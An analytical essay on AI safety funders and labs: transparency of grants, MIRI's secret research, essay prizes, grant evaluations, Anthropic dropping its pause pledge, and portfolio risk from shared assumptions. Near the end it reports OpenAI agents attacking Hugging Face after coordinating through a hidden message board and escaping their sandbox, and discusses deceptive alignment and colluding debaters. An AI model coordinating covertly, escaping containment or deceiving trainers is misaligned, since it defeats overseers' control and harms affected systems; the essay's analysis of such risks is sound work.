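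This still falls short of Muehlhauser's standard, because Founders Pledge didn't say how sure it was of any of these claims. It could have added something like this, with better numbers: "We think there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will halve the institute's budget by 2028, based on conversations with three officials. We guess that the campaign will reduce this to 27 per cent, but we have no direct evidence for that." This would take a few minutes to write and would show that the whole case depends on a three-point reduction that nobody has measured. If the funder made 20 such forecasts, readers could eventually see how good its judgement was.

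### MIRI's secret research

In November 2018, MIRI made secrecy the default for its research. It would keep most results internal unless it made "an explicit decision to release" them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful because other researchers would learn what happens when an organisation withholds its research by default.

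MIRI feared that its results might speed up progress towards superintelligence. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the research only in general terms. Soares's team wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. The alternative would be just as widely applicable, but the resulting systems would be easier to understand and align. Soares wrote that none of the team expected the research to end soon.

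A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach by December 2020. In comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee wrote that, in their personal view, an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its main focus.

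It is hard to know whether openness would have helped. One reader of MIRI's announcement thought secrecy was sensible because it would help the researchers concentrate. But Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge the work mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. Such research needs critics more than research with a clear test of success does, and somebody outside MIRI might have found the flaw a year earlier. Soares also hoped to pass the team's new understanding to future AI developers, so the secrecy would have had to end if the research succeeded.

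MIRI could also have decided case by case what to publish. Before 2018, it carefully checked logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and then released it. It made exceptions even under the new policy. When Evan Hubinger joined, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default.

A summary of a dangerous idea may reveal too much, because learning that a method works shows other developers where to look. Delaying publication helps only if the danger fades, and nobody knows when that will happen. But MIRI could publish how many people worked on a secret project, how much it cost and whether it is still running, without making the project any easier to copy.

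A reader asked for roughly this in 2025. The employee replied that MIRI already published some budgets and lists of work, but didn't publish complete ones because it wanted freedom to try unusual projects with a small chance of success without justifying each one at length. Fear of speeding up AI wasn't the reason. The employee accepted that donors who want to buy a clearly defined result should give less to MIRI.

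This is a good reason not to justify every project in advance, but it doesn't prevent MIRI from reporting afterwards that a project took 20 years of researchers' time and failed. The employee also said MIRI's private estimates of whether a project will work seem fairly accurate. MIRI could let donors check this by publishing the estimates and outcomes without the projects' names. If it had given each of 30 projects a 10 per cent chance and about three had worked, donors would have some evidence of good judgement without other developers learning anything about the research.

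### Staff time

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund used to publish reports explaining why they made grants. EA Funds called these reports excellent but time-consuming, and replaced them with a database of recipients, grant amounts and short project descriptions.

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged roughly 90 grants a year. If explaining each one took two hours, the managers would have needed 180 hours a year. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, most of them worked on the fund for only three to ten hours a week. Explaining every grant would therefore have been a serious burden for the part-time team, taking one manager between four months and more than a year.

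Explaining one grant in ten would take only 18 hours. Karnofsky had a similar plan in 2016, to write about grants that were especially representative or interesting, and the Transformative AI Fund also promises to explain representative ones. But when funders choose which grants to explain, even honest ones will probably find the successful and easily defended grants more interesting to write about. Choosing the grants at random would take no extra work and would stop funders from leaving out the embarrassing ones.

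Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants with the reasoning behind them. The grants average about $15,000, so funders can explain even small grants. But Manifund's 22 regrantors have made about 15 grants each, and explaining that many is much less work than explaining 90 a year.

Programme officers at Open Philanthropy used to write one document that both recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. By 2016, other staff were writing a separate public version. This gave the officers more time for grantmaking, but it made publishing extra work. The public version was also no longer useful to anyone inside the organisation, so it became an obvious thing to cut.

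### Private grants in public totals

Some grantees have good reasons to stay anonymous. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* mentions people in countries whose governments have targeted those who run charitable projects. Others simply want privacy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients, though it still published the grant amounts and the general area of their work. This is a sensible compromise, but in a small field a detailed description of the work can identify someone almost as well as a name.

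The LTFF stopped requiring applicants to accept public reporting. Its former manager had pushed for this change and believes it led to better grants. This is plausible, because a government employee or someone planning to leave an AI company might not apply if their grant had to be made public. But outsiders can't check her claim, because the grants that would support it aren't public.

The Transformative AI Fund handles private grants well. If it and the grantee agree that the work should stay private, it leaves the grant out of its public database but still counts it in its totals. Suppose it makes 12 grants worth $800,000 in a quarter and lists ten of them, worth $600,000. Donors can see that two private grants accounted for 25% of the money, and can ask questions if that share rises to 50%.

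The rule works less well when there are few grants. If only one grant is private, anybody can work out its size by subtracting the public grants from the total. The fund also plans to break its totals down by cause and grant size, which could reveal what the grant was for. It could avoid this by rounding the figures or combining several quarters.

The first report was due before the end of 2026. A search on 4 December did not find it, but the fund still had almost four weeks to publish. Until it does, donors have little information with which to judge the fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* states that the organisation has not yet evaluated the fund.

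Coefficient Giving could adopt the same rule. It says its databases include the vast majority of its grants, but readers can't check this unless it also publishes the number and total value of the grants it leaves out. A yearly total of "over $1 billion" is too imprecise for readers to work out how much is missing.

Readers can't tell from totals whether a grantmaker funded a friend or former colleague. A funder could report how many of its private grants went to people with ties to the decision-makers, and have someone who wasn't involved in the grants check the number.

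### Political opponents

Funders who support a campaign for a new law often don't want its opponents to know the plan. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that publishing too much about grantees' plans could help opponents anticipate those plans, and that some opponents might harass the staff. He also feared that people would misunderstand work on AI risk, with some thinking Open Philanthropy was alarmist and hostile to technology and others thinking it was obsessed with technology and overconfident.

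Delaying publication solves most of the tactical problem, because a plan is much less useful to opponents after the vote unless the campaigners intend to use the same methods again. In sensitive cases, Karnofsky planned to withhold even the recipient and the amount until Open Philanthropy had found a good way to talk about the grant. He expected such cases to be rare, but this delay had no end date, so it could become permanent. Outsiders could much more easily trust a rule such as "we publish two years after the grant unless somebody would be in danger". Citizens also have a legitimate interest in knowing who pays to change their laws, so political grants need a stronger reason for secrecy than most others.

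Muehlhauser has argued that much of the progress on AI risk happens out of public sight. His examples include the network of government safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He credits dozens of people who worked on these for years, and thinks public argument is a small, though perhaps necessary, part of the work.

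Muehlhauser is probably right that officials negotiate more freely in private. But the code and the export controls are public, so only the discussions that led to them needed to be confidential. A funder could publish its reasons for supporting such work once the discussions are over. Muehlhauser also notes that many of the people involved had read about AI risk years before, so their private work depended partly on someone else's decision to publish. He doesn't want people who expect disaster to keep quiet, because he thinks the lack of political will is the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk.

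### Speaking frankly

A grantmaker may believe that a project is good but that its founder is a poor manager. If grantmakers expect every assessment to become public, they will probably stop writing such criticisms down, and the funder will make worse decisions. The funder can avoid this by publishing a summary that explains why it supported the project but leaves out what each grantmaker said about the founder. Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem, since the remarks will be almost as hurtful in two years.

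Anonymity also lets people speak frankly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a committee that makes grants without taking applications and includes two to five anonymous voters, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. These voters can oppose a well-connected group without making an enemy of it, but nobody outside the fund can tell whether they are friends with the people they support.

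Frank reasons for refusing a grant are even harder to publish, because they could damage an applicant's chances elsewhere. A funder could instead publish a yearly breakdown of the applications it refused, showing for example that 40 per cent were outside its scope, 35 per cent weren't promising enough, 20 per cent suited another funder better and 5 per cent looked harmful. This would at least tell applicants how common each reason was, without embarrassing anyone.

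### What silence costs

In 2024 Muehlhauser tried to correct several misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded. He wrote that it turned down the vast majority of opportunities, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. Often, he said, staff thought a project was good but had other priorities that quarter, or believed another organisation was better placed to fund it.

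A good project can lose potential funders when they guess at why others refused it. If four funders refuse a project because they are short of staff, a fifth may assume that all four independently judged the project to be bad, and refuse it too.

Muehlhauser's correction was also incomplete. He wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy projects to several funders, but a reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some work of this kind. He said the limits were fuzzy but much narrower than the rumoured refusal to fund anything even slightly right of centre. One critic thought most people had taken the original statement to mean that Good Ventures had no such objection.

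Muehlhauser didn't think this should discourage anyone. He wrote that millions of dollars were available for conservative groups working on catastrophic risk, but that his team had found only a few good opportunities after years of searching. The critic suspected that Good Ventures' reluctance was partly why there were so few good groups, since founders are less likely to start a group if they expect its largest potential funder to refuse. Coefficient Giving now says openly that Good Ventures declines some conservative groups, so founders at least know to ask for introductions to other donors.

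A reader also helped Muehlhauser correct a mistake. To show that people funded by Open Philanthropy often criticised AI companies, he posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. The list included journalists from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. The reader doubted that Open Philanthropy had ever funded Future Perfect, and the colleague checked and found that it hadn't.

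The critic estimated that about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures, and offered to bet on it. Muehlhauser said that was wrong, especially for his own team. Open Philanthropy could have settled most of the argument by publishing how much each donor gave on its recommendation, with small donors grouped together to protect their privacy. The two would still have disagreed about how much credit Open Philanthropy deserved for other donors' grants.

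## Inviting criticism and changing course

In March 2025, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, three times what the critic had guessed. Public disagreement can get a number like this corrected, although Berger didn't say that the dispute had prompted him to publish it. Cases where criticism changed what an organisation did are much harder to find, even though some funders have offered large sums for criticism.

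### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that their whole concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", that they might not be concerned enough, or that they might be funding the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, so they published their estimates and how far an argument would have to shift those estimates to win a prize.

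| Claim | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control leads to an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds. The thresholds made it easier to win by arguing that AI was safe. Moving the estimate from 15 per cent to 75 per cent means multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 17, while moving it to 3 per cent means dividing them by only about 6. This seems a reasonable bias for a fund that was already worried, since its staff were more likely to have overlooked good arguments against their view.

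The fund also addressed a conflict of interest. Beckstead and his colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so they arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant would get at least $200,000.

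Nobody found out how well this worked, because FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Beckstead suggested that entrants take their work to a smaller contest at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy (2023) held an essay contest on how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's beliefs, but published the range of their estimates, which was about 10 to 45 per cent for AGI by 2043 and about 5 to 50 per cent for catastrophe. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

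The contest received 135 entries and paid out $225,000, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Two entries won first prizes of $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial market prices don't reflect an expectation of AGI within 30 years, and Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI's capabilities will suddenly outpace its alignment. Second prizes of $37,500 each went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) below 1 per cent by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the chance of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each, Cohen for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Bates for an essay on how forecasts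 of AI risk handle uncertain inputs.

At least four of the six winners therefore gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later, so Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to pay people who disagreed with it. Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that the contest's top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute, but Schukraft's announcement describes the institute's $75,000 as a separate award. The institute had run a 2022 tournament on existential risks, and Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, though it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

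Schukraft doesn't say whether any judge changed their estimate. The judges must have found something that affected their beliefs, because the scoring depended on it, but they also rewarded some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. Each judge could have written down two probabilities before reading the finalists and two afterwards, and Open Philanthropy could have published these probabilities without names.

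Even that would have measured beliefs rather than decisions. Neither funder said what it would stop or start funding if its estimates changed. If the FTX Future Fund had lowered its estimate of catastrophe from 15 to 7 per cent, each dollar spent on preventing it would have looked about half as valuable. That would have been a strong reason to move money elsewhere if AI grants were only slightly better than the fund's next-best option, but no reason if they were ten times better. The reasons Berger later gave for changing Open Philanthropy's technical AI spending don't include the contest.

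### Grading old grants

An evaluation of past grants is closer to a funder's decisions. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the results of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in late 2018 and early 2019. Recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere evaluated 23 grants and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

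| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or beat expectations, and they received 41 per cent of the money. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent. Six grants, which received more than a third of the money, had very little information available. If all six had gone well, the rate would have been 74 per cent. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

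Sempere did a brief internet search for each recipient, hoping to get most of the value of a full evaluation with little effort. This worked well for Robert Miles, whose videos went from an average of about 20,000 views to 107,000. It worked less well for a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, because Sempere doesn't speak Russian and had to rely on the organiser's own account.

The word "expected" is a bigger problem, because Sempere had to judge for himself what a grant should have achieved. The fund's managers had published reasons for these grants, which made the exercise possible. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), for example, explains a round of 21 grants worth $875,150. But Sempere found some of the reasoning opaque. If the managers had written "we think there is a 30 per cent chance that his videos will average 50,000 views within two years", he could have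 checked their forecasts as well as the recipients' results.

Sempere thought the success rate might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. This is possible, but a hits-based funder depends mostly on how good its best results are. Nobody knows whether Miles's viewers became researchers or donors, so it is hard to judge the value of his success from his view count.

Sempere didn't publish his assessments of individual grants, apart from two examples. He thought that a mistaken judgement could do a recipient disproportionate harm, and that most failures were honest bets that hadn't worked out. Some of the fund's managers read the private version and found it at least somewhat useful, but nobody has named a grant they made or refused because of it. Sempere noticed that recipients with experience of the kind of work they proposed had done much better. A fund that acted on this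 would probably have more successes, but it would turn away people who couldn't afford to work unpaid first.

### MIRI stops betting on research

In 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over the technical research it had done for most of its existence. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and they thought the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss extinction from AI.

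Both reasons are new evidence of a kind. MIRI's secret research had disappointed its own staff. Turning to policy went against their 2018 forecast and meant giving up the work MIRI was best known for, which makes it less likely that they were looking for an excuse.

MIRI's failed research supports more than one conclusion. The work would probably fail if alignment is extremely hard, or if alignment is only moderately hard and MIRI's concepts don't fit real AI systems, as some critics had said for years. MIRI's leaders concluded that alignment is extremely hard. Most of the research is secret, so outsiders can't examine it to see which explanation fits better.

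There is no sign that those critics caused the change, since MIRI didn't adopt their view of the problem. No outside body seems to have forced it either. The new public interest in AI was more an opportunity than a pressure, but it might have drawn MIRI into policy even if the research had been going somewhat better. The published reasons don't show how much this interest mattered compared with the poor progress of the research.

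### Coefficient Giving catches up

Coefficient Giving changed course by greatly expanding work it already believed in. In March 2025 Berger wrote that its rate of spending on technical AI safety in 2024 had been "too slow" and that it was now trying to catch up. The funder had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and its search for an experienced outsider to run the programme had failed. It had also been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, and was then slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

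Peter Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024, and it then invited proposals for at least $40 million of research. Coefficient Giving reports that technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. It also changed its approval process so the team could decide faster. By then it thought the field was short of money and people but no longer short of useful research directions.

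Better models provided new evidence, which probably explains much of the increase. The funder's total giving also grew by over 50 per cent, but if giving to technical safety had grown only at that rate, it would have reached about $70 million, so overall growth doesn't explain most of the rise. A new head and a faster process could account for some of it even if nobody had changed their mind about the research. Berger doesn't mention outside critics or pressure from donors as a cause, and his figures don't show how much of the rise came from better evidence and how much from having enough staff.

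His admission is unusually direct, but it would be more useful if he said which technical grants had gone badly and what results the funder had hoped for. Without that, readers can't tell whether the funder was right to spend little in 2022 but slow to notice that things had changed, or whether it had misjudged the research all along. If it was slow, it should review its assumptions more often, but if it misjudged the research, it should get better advice on what good research looks like.

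Berger also wrote that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out. The funder acted on its change of mind by spending $157 million, but that does not show the change was correct.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Outsiders had relied on the commitment in a way that nobody had relied on Coefficient Giving's grant budget.

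Anthropic says the old policy had partly worked. It led the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and an extensive laboratory trial left the question open. Governments had also become less interested in regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

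Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting, explains the change differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He mainly blames flaws in the policy's design. A rigid commitment can make safety staff spend time on compliance when something else matters more, and nobody can predict the right safeguards years ahead. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the expected protections by then without a pause that might last for years. He thought such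 a pause would be a mistake while rivals carried on. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he writes that it wasn't prompted by a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely.

The ambiguous test results are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but not a sufficient reason to drop the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could also wait. The case for dropping it depends on competition, which was already a known concern in 2023. When METR proposed such policies that year, with Karnofsky's help, it discussed what would happen if careful companies slowed down and others rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause. The difference by 2026 was that keeping the pledge might soon require a major sacrifice.

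Anthropic's earlier policies did have an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second allowed it to do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did worse, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The default has therefore changed, even if defenders can say that the pledge was always conditional.

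Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had earlier dismissed a critic by writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy's lines were clear, not that they would never move. This is a strained reading of what he wrote, and the company benefited if people took a job there or stopped criticising it because they believed the lines would never move.

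Hardly any of these critics think Anthropic should pause simply because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break a promise should answer for it. Zvi agrees and gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between the pledge and a release.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's policy change and then became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. The change didn't weaken any existing safeguards, but Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their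 own policies. They also point out that Anthropic could have made other binding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

Evidence and pressure both contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, and the company's accounts don't show which mattered more. But Karnofsky's argument suggests that Anthropic would have dropped it even if its tests had given clear answers, as long as competition had been just as fierce. Public criticism seems to have had little influence, although Karnofsky had evidently been criticising the policy from inside the company for a year.

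### Telling a revision from an excuse

An organisation that wants to change course can nearly always find a respectable reason. Readers can judge that reason much better if the organisation wrote down beforehand what would change its mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company names one condition that would release it from a promise, and the condition has a 20 per cent chance of coming true. An honest company drops the promise if the condition comes true, and in 5 per cent of other cases because of something it couldn't have foreseen. A dishonest company drops the promise whatever happens. Somebody who at first thinks the company is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and then sees it drop the promise, should reach the following conclusions.

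| What the reader knows | Chance that the company is honest |
|---|---|
| The company never wrote down a condition | 19% |
| It wrote one down, and the condition came true | 50% |
| It wrote one down, and the condition didn't come true | 5% |

A written condition protects an honest company from much of the suspicion it would otherwise face, which is a good reason to write one even if nobody demands it. It can't prove that a company is honest, because a dishonest one may be lucky.

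For a pledge to pause, the company could record something like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Why it is making the promise | A pause would give it time to finish its safeguards and might persuade rivals to stop |
| Which problems it already knows about | There is a 70 per cent chance that rivals will carry on, and this alone won't release it |
| What would release it | Two rivals release models above the same threshold, with weaker safeguards, within six months |
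| What it will do instead | Keep its current safeguards and announce the change 60 days before acting on it |
| Who decides whether the condition has come true | A named outside reviewer who owns no shares in the company |

The known problems are the easiest item to forget. If Anthropic had listed them in 2023, it would have had to decide whether competition was a reason to break the pledge. If it had said no, it could hardly have cited competition in 2026. If it had prominently said yes, fewer people would have believed that the pledge was binding.

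A funder can keep the same kind of record for its strategy. Coefficient Giving's staff already make and track predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve. In 2022 they could also have recorded a plan to double technical grants once researchers had reproduced deceptive behaviour in a real model, and named someone to check every six months whether this had happened. The funder would then have known how late it was in increasing those grants, and might have increased them sooner.

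Some changes will still come from events that nobody foresaw. The organisation should then say what happened, when it found out and why it hadn't expected it. Readers should be more suspicious if the change also saves it money or trouble. Anthropic sensibly says in its current policy that it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". According to its website, it has also published three further versions of the policy since February, each with the changes marked. Readers can see what changed, but they still have to trust the company's explanation of why.

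Critics should also record what would prove them wrong, in terms specific enough to check. Zvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused "for an extended period" at significant cost to itself. In November 2026, according to Mathur, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next leading model until January. Zvi never said how long an extended period was, so readers can disagree about whether he owes them an admission. A minimum such as 60 days would have made the length easy to check.

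## Testing a set of strategies against error

A funder may discover a mistake only after spending the money, even if it has written down what would change its mind. It can look for mistakes earlier by supposing that one of its beliefs is false and working out how much of the plan would still make sense. The easiest beliefs to test this way are the probabilities behind the budget and the assumption that different strategies will fail independently.

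### Getting the odds wrong

With square-root returns, the imaginary funder that gave research a 60 per cent chance of being the right strategy did best by putting 69 of its 100 units of money into research and 31 into a slowdown. Suppose its odds were badly wrong, and the true chances were 30 per cent for research and 70 per cent for a slowdown. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a mistake of this size lowers the return.

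| Research | Slowdown | If the chances are 60% and 40% | If they are 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 69 | 31 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Best possible split | | 7.2 | 7.6 |

The 69–31 split yields 0.3√69 + 0.7√31, or 6.4 out of a possible 7.6. The funder gave the larger share to research, the less effective option, and still got 84 per cent of the maximum. Putting everything into research would have yielded 3.0.

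An even split yields 7.1 whatever the odds are, because the right strategy always gets 50 units. That is about 0.1 less than a split based on the funder's estimates would yield if they were correct, and 0.7 more if they were this wrong. Investing provides some evidence for even splits. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, cites a comparison in which investors who divided their money equally did better than those who estimated each asset's performance from limited data. AI safety funders have much less data than investors do. However, an even split works well only if the list of strategies is good. Adding a third strategy that can't work would reduce the yield from 7.1 to 5.8, and anyone who got a pet project onto the list would receive a full share.

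Most of this protection comes from diminishing returns. If every unit of money did as much good as the last, the 69–31 split would yield 42 of a possible 70 when the funder was wrong, compared with 30 for research alone. When the funder was right, the split would yield 54 instead of 60. It would therefore be worth having only if the funder saw at least a one-in-three chance that it had made this particular mistake. But a funder with that much doubt should have estimated 50 per cent rather than 60, since weighting the two estimates by their probabilities gives 50.

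Splitting the money also stops helping if the strategies interfere with each other. If each unit spent on research cancels a unit spent on the slowdown, the 69–31 split yields 2.5 when the odds are wrong, which is worse than research alone. None of these figures account for sign uncertainty, because a strategy in this example can fail but can't do harm.

### Failing together

Suppose a funder supports four strategies, each with a 30 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe by itself. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

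Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that all four strategies depend on the same assumption, such as that ten years remain before transformative AI arrives. The assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and if it is, each strategy has a 60 per cent chance of working. Each strategy still has a 30 per cent chance overall, so a grantmaker who assessed them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that all four fail is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴, or 51 per cent, because they all fail if the assumption is false (a shared-cause failure).

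The funder has money for one more project and can choose between three.

| Extra project | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| A fifth strategy with a 30% chance that needs the same assumption | 50.5% |
| A fifth strategy with a 10% chance that doesn't need it | 46.2% |
| Work that raises the chance of the assumption being true from 50% to 60% | 41.5% |

Adding the strategy with a 30 per cent chance to this portfolio helps less than a sixth as much as adding the one with a 10 per cent chance, although it looks three times as good on its own. Even a long shot with a 2 per cent chance would add more. The option in the last row adds more still, which is an argument for including work that gains time if most of the portfolio depends on having time.

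In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar calculation for alignment techniques. AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections at once, any one of which should be enough on its own. Ten protections that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same circumstances, they would all fail 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

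To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three cheapest techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. Five of the seven conditions might make all three fail. For instance, a model might learn early in its training to fake good behaviour, or judging an answer might turn out to be about as hard as producing one.

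Two of the other techniques complement each other much better. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that becomes deceptive early in training might. The only condition that defeats both techniques is a model behaving well in training but applying the wrong lesson in new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when they do.

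The paper describes its ratings as exploratory, and at least one doesn't match its own discussion. It rates iterated amplification, in which people build stronger systems by splitting tasks among weaker ones, as safe from both deception and collusion, after explaining why it may be prone to both. Counting weaknesses also treats them all as equally likely. The result for the three cheap techniques is easier to believe than the rest, because all three depend on accurate feedback and would probably fail together if nobody could give it.

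### Four assumptions that many strategies share

A funder can test a set of strategies by asking which assumptions they share. Much of the field assumes that enough time remains, that outsiders can study developers' models, that developers act in good faith, and that governments are willing to intervene.

| If this is false | These lose most of their value | These can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time remains | Alignment research, field-building, slow legislation | Testing, defences that already exist |
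| Outsiders can study developers' models | Independent testing, much outside alignment research | Defences, a halt that inspectors enforce by counting chips |
| Developers act in good faith | Voluntary pledges, tests that only the developer can act on | Enforced laws, an inspected halt, defences |
| Governments will intervene | Regulation, a halt, deterrence | Alignment research, testing by invitation, private defences |

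The assumption about time has weakened most in 2026. By October Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and METR's reviewers found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. These are judgements, and Anthropic sells the technology it is forecasting. A funder can still test its portfolio without believing them, by asking which of its grants would have achieved something by the end of 2027. A funder that mostly pays for doctorates and new institutes might find that almost none would have.

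Access to models has improved in at least one important case. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI allowed Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers to work on its premises for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. They had access because OpenAI wanted them there. Assuming access therefore largely means assuming good faith, since a developer that stops acting in good faith can also stop letting people in. A funder that supports both outside testers and voluntary pledges has little more than one chance of restraining a developer, though it may think it has two.

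The attack is also relevant to Dung and Mai's worry about collusion. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board before they reached systems outside their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on one AI system to watch another, though it doesn't show that AI systems would conspire to deceive the people training them, which is a different and probably harder task.

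The year's evidence of good faith is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, then postponed training its next leading model in November, although no rule required it to. A funder can welcome the postponement without assuming that Anthropic will decide the same way next time.

In the United States, the assumption about governments has looked weaker since President Trump rejected new federal regulation in September. The government has shown that it can put pressure on a developer, but it did so because it considered the developer too restrictive. The Business Times reports that it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to limit some of the Pentagon's uses of its models. Relations with the company had improved by October, and an election or a serious accident could change what the government wants.

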